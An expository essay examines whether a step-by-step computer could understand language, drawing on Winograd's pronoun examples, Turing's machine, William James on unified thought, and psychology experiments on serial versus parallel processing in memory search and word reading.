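# Serial computation, parallel thought and machine understanding

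## The question and the terms it depends on

Serial computation performs elementary steps one at a time. The mathematician Alan Turing described computing this way in 1936, before electronic computers existed, and most people still picture a computer as working through small steps very quickly. Human understanding seems different. Someone who hears a sentence usually just grasps its meaning, whose parts seem to depend on one another, without noticing any small steps. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether this contrast shows that a computer cannot understand.

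In the sentence "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," nearly everyone takes "they" to mean the council. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. The pair comes from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who built an early program for conversing in English. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, an online list of such pairs, gives his 1972 wording as "city councilmen", which later writers often shorten. In an earlier version, women applied for the permit, and Winograd observed that a translator into French would have to work out who "they" were, because French has masculine and feminine words for "they".

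The pronoun is plural, so it cannot mean the permit, which leaves two groups of people. From the meanings of the words, the reader also knows that fearing is something people do and that "because" introduces a reason for the refusal. Neither grammar nor word meaning settles which group the pronoun refers to. For that, the reader needs some knowledge of town life: councils are responsible for public order, and officials who expect a riot tend to refuse permits. But this knowledge helps only if the reader also knows who refused and that the sentence is giving the reason, so all three kinds of knowledge are needed together.

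Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, sorted the knowledge behind pronouns in much the same way. In "Arthur wants to see him", grammar rules out Arthur as the person meant by "him". The meaning of "him" calls for something male and animate, and habits of conversation make the topic of the previous sentence a likely candidate. If Sam and Bill want to take the girls to the movies but "they didn't have any money", working out who "they" are requires knowing that the person who invites pays. Winograd thought that none of these kinds of knowledge could be isolated from the rest, and that it would be foolish to try to give a program everything a person knows. He therefore limited his program to a table of toy blocks. When a user typed "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", the program found two grammatical readings and rejected the one that made no sense given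 where the blocks were. The program took ten or fifteen seconds per sentence.

### The argument

The argument that a computer cannot do what the reader of the council sentence does goes like this:

1. People understand by processing many interdependent ideas together.
2. A computer takes one step at a time.
3. What works one step at a time cannot do this, or cannot have what it gives.
4. So a computer does not understand.

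Line 1 has serious backing. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton argued in the 1980s for modelling the mind with networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. They gave the example "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York", where readers understand that the speaker was flying because canyons do not fly. Meaning determines the grammar here, though the reverse also happens in other sentences. They concluded that tasks like this generally require people to consider many constraints simultaneously. But they also wrote that, over seconds and minutes, thought has a distinctly sequential character and passes from state to state perhaps two or three times a second. On their account, the simultaneous processing happens within each state.

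Line 2 describes today's ordinary computers poorly. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American research centre that runs supercomputers, virtually all stand-alone computers now have parallel hardware, and the chips behind present AI systems are far more parallel. The line is more accurate as a claim about computation in principle, as Turing defined it, because his machine is strictly serial.

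Line 3 can be read as two different claims. The first is that a step-by-step machine cannot compute what people compute when they understand. If that is right, there will be sentences where the machine gets "they" wrong however long it runs. The second is that the machine can compute all of it, get every sentence right, and still not understand. Test scores bear directly on the first claim but provide very little evidence about the second, because it predicts no mistakes.

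The philosopher John Searle distinguishes the two in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He asks whether a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain and answers that it obviously can, in the sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He also asks whether the mind is a computer program and answers that it obviously is not, citing his Chinese room, in which a person follows a program for Chinese without understanding any. So Searle rejects the first claim and agrees with line 4, but his reason is that programs are purely formal, not that they are serial.

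Another version of the first claim concerns speed. McClelland and colleagues objected that each extra constraint slows a sequential machine down, whereas people get faster when they have more constraints to exploit. But a machine that is far too slow to follow a conversation could still eventually reach the right answer.

### Serial, parallel and non-local

In parallel computation, many elementary steps take place during the same interval. For example, a serial payroll program works out one employee's pay at a time, while a parallel one divides the list of employees among several processors that work simultaneously.

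A processing step is non-local if it may depend on information held anywhere in the system, regardless of how many steps run at once. This is unrelated to non-locality in quantum mechanics. For example, a serial program that reaches the word "they" in the council sentence might fetch the verb that follows, then the subject from the start of the sentence, and then an entry on what councils are responsible for from a separate store of general facts. Ordinary computer memory lets the program fetch each of these directly, wherever it is stored, so its processing is non-local even though it does one thing at a time.

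A row of five lamps can show parallel processing that is purely local. Each lamp is wired to its immediate neighbours, and at every tick of a clock it is on if it or a neighbour was on at the previous tick. If only the leftmost lamp is lit at the start, and 1 means on and 0 means off, the row goes 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110, 11111. The system is parallel because all five lamps update at the same instant, but the first lamp makes no difference to the last until the fourth tick. In a row of a thousand lamps, this would take 999 ticks.

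The remaining combinations exist too. Several processors that share one memory are parallel and non-local, and a machine that reads one square of a tape and can only shift to the next square is serial and local. So "the mind takes everything into account at once" can mean that many things happen simultaneously or that everything is available to be taken into account, and a system can have either property without the other. A non-local step can reach *any* stored item but does not necessarily take in *every* item. A serial program that fetches one fact per step needs at least a thousand steps to weigh a thousand facts.

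### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

In the original sense, an algorithm is what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps, a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and it demands no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four. Computer scientists now use "algorithm" more widely, to include procedures in which many steps happen at the same time.

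In 1936 a "computer" was a person, and Turing set out in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) to say exactly what such a person can do. He assumed that the person could take in several squares of paper at a glance, but only up to some fixed number. He noted that a reader can recognise Theorem 1000 at a glance, but to be sure of a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 has to compare the number cited with the theorem's own number, figure by figure. He also imagined a person who works so irregularly that he never does more than one step at a sitting. Before leaving, this person writes a note that explains how to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper completely determine the state of the work at any stage.

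A Turing machine is that clerk reduced to essentials. It has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table determines whether the machine changes the symbol or moves one square, and whether it changes state. A machine that adds one to a row of strokes needs only two rules: if the square holds a stroke, it moves right; if the square is blank, it writes a stroke and stops. Starting at the left end of three strokes, it moves three times and writes once, leaving four strokes. Turing also showed that one machine, the universal Turing machine, can simulate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited.

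The Church-Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent proposal independently of Turing in the same period, without mentioning machines. Logicians accept the thesis in large part because such different definitions pick out the same functions.

People often take the thesis to claim more than this. Searle appealed to it when he said that a computer can obviously simulate the brain. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Church and Turing were writing about human calculation, and that their arguments do not support claims about simulating physical systems. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy depends on the laws of physics, and the question is open. A broader, "algorithmic" version of the thesis covers parallel procedures. A universal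 Turing machine cannot update every cell of a parallel system simultaneously, but it can calculate how the system will behave. The encyclopedia entry calls this version perhaps less secure than the original.

### Three ways for two systems to be the same

Performing a parallel step is different from calculating its result, which is why we need more than one notion of sameness. A clerk with a notepad, for instance, might have to say which of the five lamps from the earlier example will be on once the row stops changing.

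A lazy clerk notices that one lit lamp is enough to light them all, so he writes 11111 if any lamp is on at the start and 00000 if none is. He is output equivalent to the lamps, meaning that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, whatever happens in between.

A diligent clerk applies the rule to one lamp after another and writes out the rows 10000, 11000, 11100 and so on. He is simulating the lamps, which means using one system to work out, state by state, what another does. His finished rows match the lamps' states in the same order, so he is also step equivalent to them. This holds only if we count just the finished rows, because no state of the lamps corresponds to a half-written one.

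The clerk is still not causally equivalent to the lamps. Causal equivalence requires physical parts that act on one another in the same pattern. In the row of lamps, the second lamp, when on, makes the third come on. On the notepad, the second digit has no effect on the third, because the clerk makes every change.

Step equivalence needs a safeguard against matches created only by labelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes a rock that warms in the morning sun through four successive temperatures. Label the temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, and the rock's states match those of a simple circuit that keeps flipping a digit. Hardly anyone would say the rock is computing. The usual fix is to require that the match would still hold if things had gone differently. The rock fails this test because in the evening the same starting temperature leads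 to a cooler one. The diligent clerk passes because his rows would match the lamps from any starting pattern. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, also require each component in the formal description to have its own physical component, which brings step equivalence close to causal equivalence.

### Three senses of "understanding"

"Understanding" has no agreed definition, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges, and whether a machine has it may depend on the definition used. Three senses matter for the argument.

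The first sense is competent performance. A system understands the council sentence in this sense if it says who feared violence, switches its answer when the verb changes, and does as well with other sentences. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI programs on pairs like Winograd's, and *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* described the challenge as far beyond the state of the art. Language models now handle such questions routinely. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls roughly this sense functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks.

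The second sense is the right internal organisation. A program that had only stored "the council" as the answer to this one question would not qualify, nor would one that had stored a million such answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) ties three varieties of understanding to what researchers find inside a model. The lowest is an internal feature that connects the many appearances of one thing, so that "the council" and "the councillors" would both lead to the same feature. The next is a record of the current facts, which the model updates as they change. The highest is a compact mechanism that connects many facts, in place of a memorised list of them.

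The third sense is a conscious grasp of meaning, in which there is something it is like to see why the council said no. The paper on misconceptions contrasts functional understanding with a human-like, embodied and experiential kind that is close to this third sense. People who say that a computer would "still understand nothing" after getting every answer right usually have this sense in mind.

Output equivalence with a competent reader is enough for the first sense, more or less by definition. It is not enough for the second, and it is debatable whether matching steps would be enough or whether the parts must also act on one another as they do in a brain. It is disputed whether any of the equivalences is connected to the third. The argument must also use one sense throughout. If line 1 is about how readily people work out who "they" are, and line 4 is about whether machines consciously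 grasp meaning, the premise and conclusion concern different things, and the argument needs a further step to connect them.

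## Whether a thought is grasped all at once

Line 1 of the argument is that people understand by processing many interdependent ideas together. McClelland and colleagues defended this premise with examples of ambiguous sentences, but most people who find it obvious are probably relying on what understanding feels like. Someone who understands the council sentence does not seem to assemble its meaning from pieces.

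### James on the undivided thought

The classic description of that feeling comes from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). His opponents, the associationists, held that a thought about a complicated thing is a bundle of simpler ideas, one for each element. Other philosophers agreed, but added a self that joins the ideas together. James denied that such a thought is made of separate ideas. He wrote that when people think of things in relation to one another, they think of them from the outset "in a single pulse of subjectivity".

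James's main example is the thought "the pack of cards is on the table". An associationist would reason that this thought is partly of the pack and partly of the table, that a pack contains cards and a table has legs, and that the thought must therefore contain an idea for each card and each leg. James replied that the pack and the table do have these parts, but the associationist has attributed them to the thought as well. He called this kind of mistake the psychologist's fallacy.

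Saying the sentence takes time, so the thought does have parts in time, and James drew a diagram of them. A horizontal line stands for the time it takes to say the sentence, and a vertical line at any point stands for everything in the speaker's mind at that instant. Just before the first word, the whole thought is already there as an intention to say the sentence. When the speaker gets to "cards", the cards are most prominent, and later the table is. But James held that every slice, however thin, is in some fashion a thought of the whole. He made the diagram taller at the end than at the beginning because the speaker's final grasp is fuller than the intention was.

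He compared such a thought to a soap bubble for readers who still insisted that it must have parts. We can divide the bubble's surface into triangles, but they disappear when it bursts, and we can't use them to make another bubble. The comparison illustrates well how the parts of a thought depend on each other. It is less helpful on how the thought comes about, because a bubble takes time to form.

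The diagram also fits speakers better than listeners. Someone who has heard "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they" cannot yet be thinking that the council feared violence, because the next word might be "advocated". James did have some evidence that readers sense the form of a sentence in advance, since people reading a text aloud for the first time stress most words correctly. But he admitted in a footnote that if you silently repeat someone else's speech word by word, the meaning often comes in pulses, after a clause or sentence has finished. This matters because the argument is about comprehension.

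People can also feel they have grasped a whole when there is very little to grasp. James recalled a newspaper report that birds filled the treetops with their song, "making the air moist, cool, and pleasant", and supposed that many people had read it uncritically. He thought that a sentence gives most of the impression of a unified thought if its words seem to belong together and its grammar runs smoothly. So the feeling is an unreliable sign of understanding, even if understanding means only competent performance.

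### Twelve men with one word each

Another of James's arguments depends less on introspection. In an earlier chapter, available in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, he asks the reader to imagine telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

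William James argued against the theory that a state of mind is a sum of tiny units of feeling. He held that a hundred feelings remain a hundred separate feelings, none of which includes any awareness of the others. If a consciousness of the whole group arose, it would be a new, hundred-and-first feeling. An idea of *a* plus an idea of *b* is not an idea of *a* and *b* together, because whoever has the combined idea knows both things.

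Although this looks like an argument against computers, whose parts each handle a scrap of information, the twelve men are a parallel system, because they all think at the same time. But they don't communicate. If each man in turn whispers his word to a thirteenth, the thirteenth will know the sentence. James could fairly call the thirteenth man's thought a new fact, but hearing the words one at a time did not prevent it.

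James's own account of how nerves produce a unified feeling is similar. A musical tone sounds smooth, though thousands of separate vibrations a second may cause it. The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that each impulse produced its own unit of feeling and that the units then merged. James thought it more likely that the merging happens in the nerves, before anyone feels anything. He compared the impulses to men who set out in single file on a road with worse and worse bogs, where the men in front get stuck, those behind catch up, and they all arrive together. On this account, a single, undivided feeling can have a cause spread out over time.

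### Vygotsky on thought and speech

In *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) contrasted whole thoughts with piecemeal words. Someone who sees a barefoot boy in a blue shirt run past has one thought that includes the boy, the shirt, its colour, the running and the missing shoes, but needs separate words to describe them. A public speaker may take several minutes to develop one thought that was in his mind as a whole. Vygotsky compared thought to a hovering cloud that "gushes a shower of words".

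He argued that thought and speech come in different units. Someone who answers "Why has the clock stopped?" with "The clock fell" may mean "It's not my fault", and could have made the same point by saying "I was only dusting." One sentence can express several thoughts, several sentences can express the same thought, and some thoughts are never put into words.

This is good evidence that thinking is more than silent talking, but it is weaker evidence that thinking is simultaneous. People can say only one word at a time, so their words come out in sequence however they arrived at the thought. Vygotsky also described thought as "a movement, an unfolding", in which a person connects one thing with another, and that seems to take time. His examples show that thinking need not follow the order of the words, but it may still happen in some order.

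### The Mozart letter

James also quoted a letter in which Mozart supposedly wrote that he could see a whole piece in his mind at a single glance, and that he heard it all at once instead of in succession. The letter first appeared in 1815 in the *Allgemeine musikalische Zeitung*, a Leipzig music weekly. It came from Johann Friedrich Rochlitz, the weekly's first editor, who had printed a series of Mozart anecdotes there between 1798 and 1801, according to the online reference work Mozart & Material Culture.

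Scholars now regard the letter as a forgery. In it Mozart mentions writing to his father-in-law to ask for his wife's hand, but her father had died before Mozart began courting her. Mozart's widow destroyed many of his sketches and drafts, but about 320 survive. They show him writing down the most important lines first and filling in the inner parts later, and his genuine letters suggest that he liked to have a keyboard nearby when he composed. However, his first biographer, who worked with the widow, also reported that whole works came to Mozart clearly and vividly.

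But even the forged letter, in the version James quotes, describes music that arrives in bits and crumbs. These gradually join together, and the composer can survey the piece at a glance only when it is almost finished. If the letter were genuine, it would be evidence of an all-at-once experience at the end of a gradual process.

### Three claims in one phrase

James went from how a thought feels to how the brain produces it. He was sure that if we could see into the brain, we would find the same processes active through the entire sentence, each reaching its peak in turn. To judge that inference, we need to separate three things that people can mean by "all at once":

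- Unified content: what the person thinks is one connected whole. The thought behind the council sentence connects who refused, who feared violence and why.
- Simultaneous experience: the parts of that whole are present to the person in the same moment.
- Simultaneous processing: the brain events that produce the thought take place during the same interval, as in parallel computation.

A serial computer lacks simultaneous processing by definition, but not unified content or simultaneous experience, so the argument depends on simultaneous processing. However, introspection provides evidence only for unified content and perhaps for simultaneous experience.

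Unified content does not require simultaneous processing. A detective can examine one clue a day for a week and reach a conclusion that ties them together. It is more tempting to infer simultaneous processing from simultaneous experience, because if I am aware of two things at once, it seems natural that my brain must be processing them at once.

### When something is represented and when it happens

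In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguished the time a representation refers to from the time when it occurs. In their example, the British fight the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, fifteen days after a truce was signed in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta hears about the battle five days before he hears about the truce, but the letters are dated, so he can tell that the truce came first. Similarly, the phrase "B after A" mentions B first but represents A as earlier.

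The same distinction applies to simultaneity. A picture of a plus sign can be made up of nine squares in three rows, 010, 111 and 010, where 1 means black and 0 means white. A serial program reads the file one bit at a time and stores each bit as it goes. If it reads one bit per second, it gets to the top of the plus sign in second 2 and the bottom in second 8. The picture still shows the top and bottom existing at the same time, and it would do so even if the program read the file backwards. After the ninth bit, the program can check whether the middle row and the middle column are completely black, and so detect a plus sign that no single bit contains. In the same way, a photograph of a council meeting, with millions more bits, can show a councillor raising her hand while the clerk writes, however far apart their bits are in the file.

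In people, too, the order of an experience can differ from the order of the events that produce it. The psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau flashed a red spot and then, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot nearby. Viewers reported a single spot that moved and turned green about halfway across. The brain could not have added the green half of the motion until light from the green spot had reached the eye, but viewers experienced that half before they saw the spot reach its final position.

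Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no single place in the brain where an experience comes together, and so no exact moment when it happens. They also note that for many tasks, people cannot tell which of two events came first if the gap is around 50 milliseconds. A computer that performs a billion steps per second performs fifty million in that time. If a person's brain worked like that, they would have no way of noticing that the steps happened one at a time. Real nerve cells are far slower, which is a good reason to think that the brain works in parallel, but this evidence comes from physiology rather than from how thinking feels.

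Some philosophers think time is a special case. Hugh Mellor argued that a perception of something round need not be round, but that to see one event precede another, you have to see the earlier one first. Dennett and Kinsbourne conceded that the brain must preserve the timing of its signals until some circuit has registered that, say, a spot moved from left to right. But they replied that the brain can then send the information "left to right" wherever it is useful, without keeping to any particular timing. Phillips, in *Experience and Time*, argues that the temporal structure of experience cannot systematically differ from that of its objects. *Temporal Binding and the Perception/Cognition Boundary* objects that Dennett and Kinsbourne treat perceiving as a kind of representing, which blurs the line between perception and judgement.

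These objections may well be right about perceiving events. But the thought that the council feared violence is not a perception of simultaneous events, and a reader can have it about a council that never existed. An experienced moment may also be long compared with the steps that produce it. *Time consciousness* (2021) describes experienced moments as the result of integrating many shorter, unconscious moments, so that a person experiences together things that happened at different times.

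### Unity in the thought itself

A defender of James could say that the plus sign example misses the point, because nothing in the file is aware of the nine bits together. They are like the twelve men, each with his own word, and form a whole only for someone who looks at them. James quoted a similar remark about a statue, which is one thing to a spectator but may be a heap of marble particles to an ant crawling over it. On this view, a thought needs no onlooker to make it whole, because it is whole for the person who thinks it. If that is right, a serial process could produce unified content without producing a unified thought. Test scores could not refute this reply, because it concerns understanding as a conscious grasp of meaning.

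To establish the reply, we would first need evidence that the thought itself is unified, and not just its object. Introspection is a poor source of such evidence, for a reason James himself gave. He warned against concluding that a thought has many parts because its object does. Concluding that a thought is undivided because its object is one connected situation looks like the same mistake in reverse. The example of the twelve men is better evidence, because it shows that a single thinker has to know all the words. But a single thinker can learn them one after another, as the thirteenth man did.

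The defender would also need to explain why nerve cells can produce this unity and serial steps cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose has looked for an explanation in quantum mechanics, but James offers none. James denied that small units of feeling can make up a larger feeling, and he held that a physical thing is likewise only our name for atoms grouped in a certain way. By that standard, a brain has no more unity of its own than a computer has. James left open whether a soul was needed to supply the unity.

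James did mention one physical condition for unity. If damage cuts the paths between the hearing centre and the rest of the cortex, the words a patient hears lose their connection to his other ideas. James used this against Spencer, reasoning that if units of feeling merged in a separate mental realm, cutting the nerves should make no difference. The example suggests that unity depends on whether the parts can affect one another. A serial program that can fetch any stored item partly meets that condition, since any item can affect what the program does with any other, although only one step happens at a time. To use James's argument against the computer, someone would have to show that working one step at a time itself prevents unity, for example by finding that a person's thoughts lose their unity when the areas of the brain stay connected but can only act one after another.

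## What experiments show about serial and parallel steps in human comprehension

The feeling of grasping a thought all at once is weak evidence about how the brain produces the thought, so psychologists have looked for other evidence. They can choose what a person sees and record the answer and how long it took, but they cannot watch the steps in between. Functional MRI shows fairly precisely where brain activity occurs, but it measures changes in blood flow that take seconds, and the steps may last a few hundredths of a second.

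Whether comprehension is serial or parallel depends partly on what counts as an item. Everyone agrees that millions of cells in the eye respond to a page of print in parallel. Psychologists disagree about whether people can also process larger items in parallel, for example by checking two memorised digits, recognising two words or making two decisions at once.

### Sternberg's memory scan

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) used response times to study how people search a list they have just memorised. Eight students saw lists of one to six digits, one at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it had not. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so their speed was more informative than their accuracy.

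Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. On Sternberg's fitted straight line, people took about 435 milliseconds to answer with one digit in memory and about 625 with six. The line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in average times. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, at 25 to 30 digits a second. If all the comparisons started and ended together, six digits would take no longer than one.

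As the list grew, "yes" and "no" answers slowed down at the same rate. If people stopped searching when they found a match, they would need only three and a half comparisons on average to find a digit in a list of six, so the line for "yes" should be half as steep. Sternberg inferred that the search runs to the end of the list even after it has found the digit. He suggested that this could save time if checking for a match is slow, because a search that can stop early has to check after every digit.

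The students reported that they silently repeated the digits. But the search was about four times as fast as people can silently say digits, so Sternberg thought the repetition was a separate process that kept the list in memory. If he was right, the students went through a series of steps without noticing. Practice did not speed up the steps. In another experiment, people had already used the same list on about 120 trials on average, and each digit still added 38 ms.

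Sternberg also considered a subtler parallel process, in which the comparisons start together, each takes a random amount of time, and the person answers when the slowest one ends. This would also take longer with more digits, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. He calculated the largest increase that such a process could produce if the comparisons did not affect one another, and the increase he had measured was larger.

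### How one kind of process imitates the other

That calculation assumes that each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it does alone. From the early 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend and others worked out what happens without that assumption. They showed that large classes of serial and parallel models predict the same response times, as Townsend (1990) explains in his review, *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*.

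Suppose a person processes two items in parallel, and each item has about a 1% chance of finishing in any given millisecond, however long it has already been running. One item alone then takes 100 ms on average. While both are running, there is about a 2% chance per millisecond that one of them finishes, so the first finishes after 50 ms on average. The remaining item still has a 1% chance per millisecond, so it takes another 100 ms on average, and the pair takes 150 ms on average.

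The person could instead pick one of the two items at random, spend a random time averaging 50 ms on it, and then start on the other, which takes a random time averaging 100 ms. This serial process produces exactly the same distribution of finishing times, and each item comes first equally often. The times therefore can't distinguish the two processes, however many trials are run.

A parallel process can also produce Sternberg's straight line. This happens if a person has a fixed processing capacity, shared equally among the unfinished items. If one item alone takes 100 ms on average, two items each run at half speed, and the first finishes after 100 ms on average. The remaining item then gets the full capacity and takes another 100 ms on average. Three items take 300 ms and four take 400. Sternberg's results follow this pattern, with 38 ms instead of 100. If every item ran at full speed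 however many there were, one to four items would take 100, 150, 183 and 208 ms. Sternberg had ruled out this flattening curve.

The serial and parallel processes in these examples are output equivalent, even if we count the time taken as part of the output. But they are not step equivalent, because early on the parallel process is working on two items while the serial one is working on only one. Townsend similarly pointed out that a parallel machine built of wires or neurons does not run like a serial one just because the same mathematics describes their times.

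He also complained that psychologists still took response times that rise as items are added as proof of serial processing, decades after others had pointed out the mistake. Rising times show only that capacity is limited, although times that stay flat are good evidence for parallel processing.

### Designs that can tell them apart

Some experiments can still distinguish serial from parallel processing. One design fills a display with targets and asks people to answer as soon as they find any target. A second target doesn't make a serial searcher faster, because the first item checked is a target. A parallel searcher has two chances to finish early and, with the numbers above, would take 50 ms instead of 100. People usually answer faster when there are extra targets, which favours parallel processing, at least for simple shapes and letters.

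In another design, experimenters slow down two parts of the task separately. Suppose a person has to process two letters, each letter takes 100 ms, and dimming a letter adds 40 ms. A serial reader takes 200 ms when both letters are bright, 240 when one is dim and 280 when both are. A parallel reader, who has to wait for both letters, takes 100 ms when they are bright, 140 when one is dim and still 140 when both are. Real processing times vary from trial to trial, so in practice dimming the second letter also slows a parallel reader, but by less than dimming the first.

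Experimenters can also limit viewing time, showing five items either together for 200 ms or one at a time for 200 ms each. A serial processor has only about 40 ms per item when they appear together, so it should make more mistakes that way, whereas a parallel processor with unlimited capacity should do equally well both ways. In experiments of this type, people did about equally well both ways.

The results of such designs depend on the material. Townsend reported signs that people compare simple patterns in parallel but more complex ones serially. The results may also depend on the person. Townsend and Fifić applied stronger tests to memory search in *Parallel versus serial processing and individual differences in high-speed search* (2004) and found that some people searched serially and others in parallel. Sternberg's average line could therefore have come from a mixture of serial and parallel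 searchers.

### Reading several words at a glance

The words in a sentence depend on one another, unlike the digits in a memorised list, so reading is a closer test of the premise that people process interdependent ideas together. Readers look directly at most words, but they begin to process the next word before their eyes reach it. Some researchers conclude that people recognise neighbouring words in parallel. Others think that readers attend to one word at a time, and that their attention moves to the next word before their eyes do.

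In 2017 Joshua Snell and Jonathan Grainger, who favour parallel reading, revived an old finding called the sentence superiority effect. They flashed four words for a fifth of a second, covered them with a pattern, and asked people which word had been in a particular position. People did better when the words formed a correct sentence than when the same words were scrambled. Massol, Mirault and Grainger (2021), in *The contribution of semantics to the sentence superiority effect*, used French sentences such as the one for "her friend dances well". Grammar also helps people identify single letters. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification* (2025), people were better at identifying the V in "HE LOOKS OVER THERE" than in "THERE HE OVER LOOKS".

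A fast serial reader might show the same effect by using the words recognised first to guess the rest. A sentence is also easier to remember than jumbled words while waiting to learn which word to report. According to the 2024 review *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, recordings of the brain's electrical activity show the effect about 270 ms after the words appear, which supporters of parallel reading consider too early for guesswork. But 270 ms is long enough for seven of the comparisons Sternberg measured, so the timing does not rule out rapid serial steps.

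Another finding once used to support parallel reading is ambiguous. People often fail to notice when two words in a sentence have swapped places, which suggests that the brain takes in several words together and loses track of their order. *The transposed-word effect provides no unequivocal evidence for parallel processing* (2023) reports the same failure with displays that forced people to read one word at a time.

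Even supporters of parallel reading find that it covers only a few words. Mlinarič, Los and Snell (2025), in *On the spatial limits of parallel word processing in reading*, briefly showed people a word with three others on each side. In some displays, one of the six neighbours was a copy of the middle word. The copy affected recognition only when it was directly next to the middle word, both in a test of 49 people and in an online test of 98. The researchers concluded that people process about three words in parallel.

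Fallon and Pylkkänen (2024), in *Language at a glance*, studied what the brain detects first when a whole sentence appears. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active nerve cells to the millisecond. Thirty-six people saw three words for 300 ms, then a second string, and said whether the two were the same. They were right 94.06% of the time for sentences like "nurses clean wounds" and 89.74% for lists like "hearts lungs livers". From about 125 ms, an area in the left temporal lobe responded more strongly to the sentences.

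The area's fast response was much the same for "nurses cleans wounds", which is ungrammatical, and "wounds clean nurses", which makes no sense. The extra response disappeared for "wounds nurses clean", as in "the wounds nurses clean require careful attention". Fallon and Pylkkänen concluded that the brain was detecting a rough sentence pattern before it worked out the meaning. So the early response cannot be the moment when a reader grasps who did what to whom, which a reader of the council sentence needs to know to work out who "they" are.

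### Recognising two words in the same instant

The strongest evidence for serial reading comes from experiments that leave people no time to switch from one word to another. White, Palmer and Boynton (2018), in *Evidence of Serial Processing in Visual Word Recognition*, flashed pairs of nouns, one on each side of the point where people were looking, and replaced them almost immediately with meaningless strings of consonants. People judged the category of one word or of both. The researchers adjusted the timing so that each person got about 80% right when judging only one word.

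If people can recognise both words in parallel without loss, they should still get 80% right on each. If they have time to recognise only one, they should get 80% right on that word and 50% on the other by guessing, an average of 65%. The researchers also tested a model in between, in which people divide a fixed capacity between the two words. The results fitted the model in which people recognise one word and guess the other. As that model also predicts, when people were right about one word, they were less likely to be right about the other.

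When people judged the colour of the letters instead, they did as well with two words as with one. So they could attend to both places, and the limit arose somewhere in recognising the words. White, Palmer and Boynton (2019), in *Visual word recognition*, put the words above and below the point of gaze, where they are easier to see, and tried other masking patterns. People still seemed to recognise only one word at a time, both when judging whether a word named a living thing and when judging whether the letters formed an English word.

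Experiments that add a second target lead to the same conclusion. Johnson, Palmer and colleagues write in *Evidence from partially valid cueing that words are processed serially* (2022) that a second target speeds people up when they are looking for a simple feature, but that earlier research found no such gain for words.

Neither side accepts that the other's method settles whether people read words serially or in parallel. The serial side long argued that parallel readers should recognise "dog" faster when "cat" is next to it, and that studies of sentence reading have mostly failed to find this. *Word position coding in reading is noisy* sets out the reply that readers have to keep the words' identities apart because each has its own role in the sentence, so parallel reading would not produce this effect. The 2019 letter *You Can't Recognize Two Words Simultaneously* argued that only experiments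 that control the time available for each word can answer the question. But such experiments show two unrelated nouns for a fraction of a second, which is very unlike reading a sentence.

In *Serial processing of two words becomes parallel when they combine*, Anupindi, Eisler and White first confirmed the usual result with unrelated words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.82 when they attended to one word and about 0.64 when they attended to two, close to the 0.66 expected if they recognised one word and guessed the other. The same people then judged whether pairs such as "water" above "fall" formed a compound word. Someone who recognises only one of the words can only guess, but the participants did better than guessing.

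In another experiment, people typed the word at one of the two positions without knowing that some pairs formed compounds. They did better with compounds than they could have if they recognized only one word at a time. Anupindi and her colleagues suggested that the serial process may handle one unit of meaning at a time, and that a unit can span two strings of letters. Alternatively, people may process both words in parallel without awareness and become conscious of them one at a time.

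### A snapshot, then a sequence

The newest brain studies suggest that both sides are partly right, but about different stages. In *Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words*, Chauhan, McCook and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people words mixed with strings of fake letters and asked how many real words there had been. People made more mistakes when two words appeared together than one after the other. But the brain's reading areas responded just as strongly both ways, so they must have registered both words.

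These areas normally respond more to rare words than to common ones, which suggests that they help identify words. This difference was smaller when two words appeared together, although the statistical evidence was modest. The researchers could explain the pattern with either a serial model or a parallel model in which the words slow each other down, which is the ambiguity Townsend described.

They favoured a combination in which the brain takes in the letters of both words in parallel and then identifies the words one at a time. The limit may begin even earlier, because Campbell, Oppenheimer and White (2024), in *Severe processing capacity limits for sub-lexical features of letter strings*, found evidence of a similar limit for features smaller than a word.

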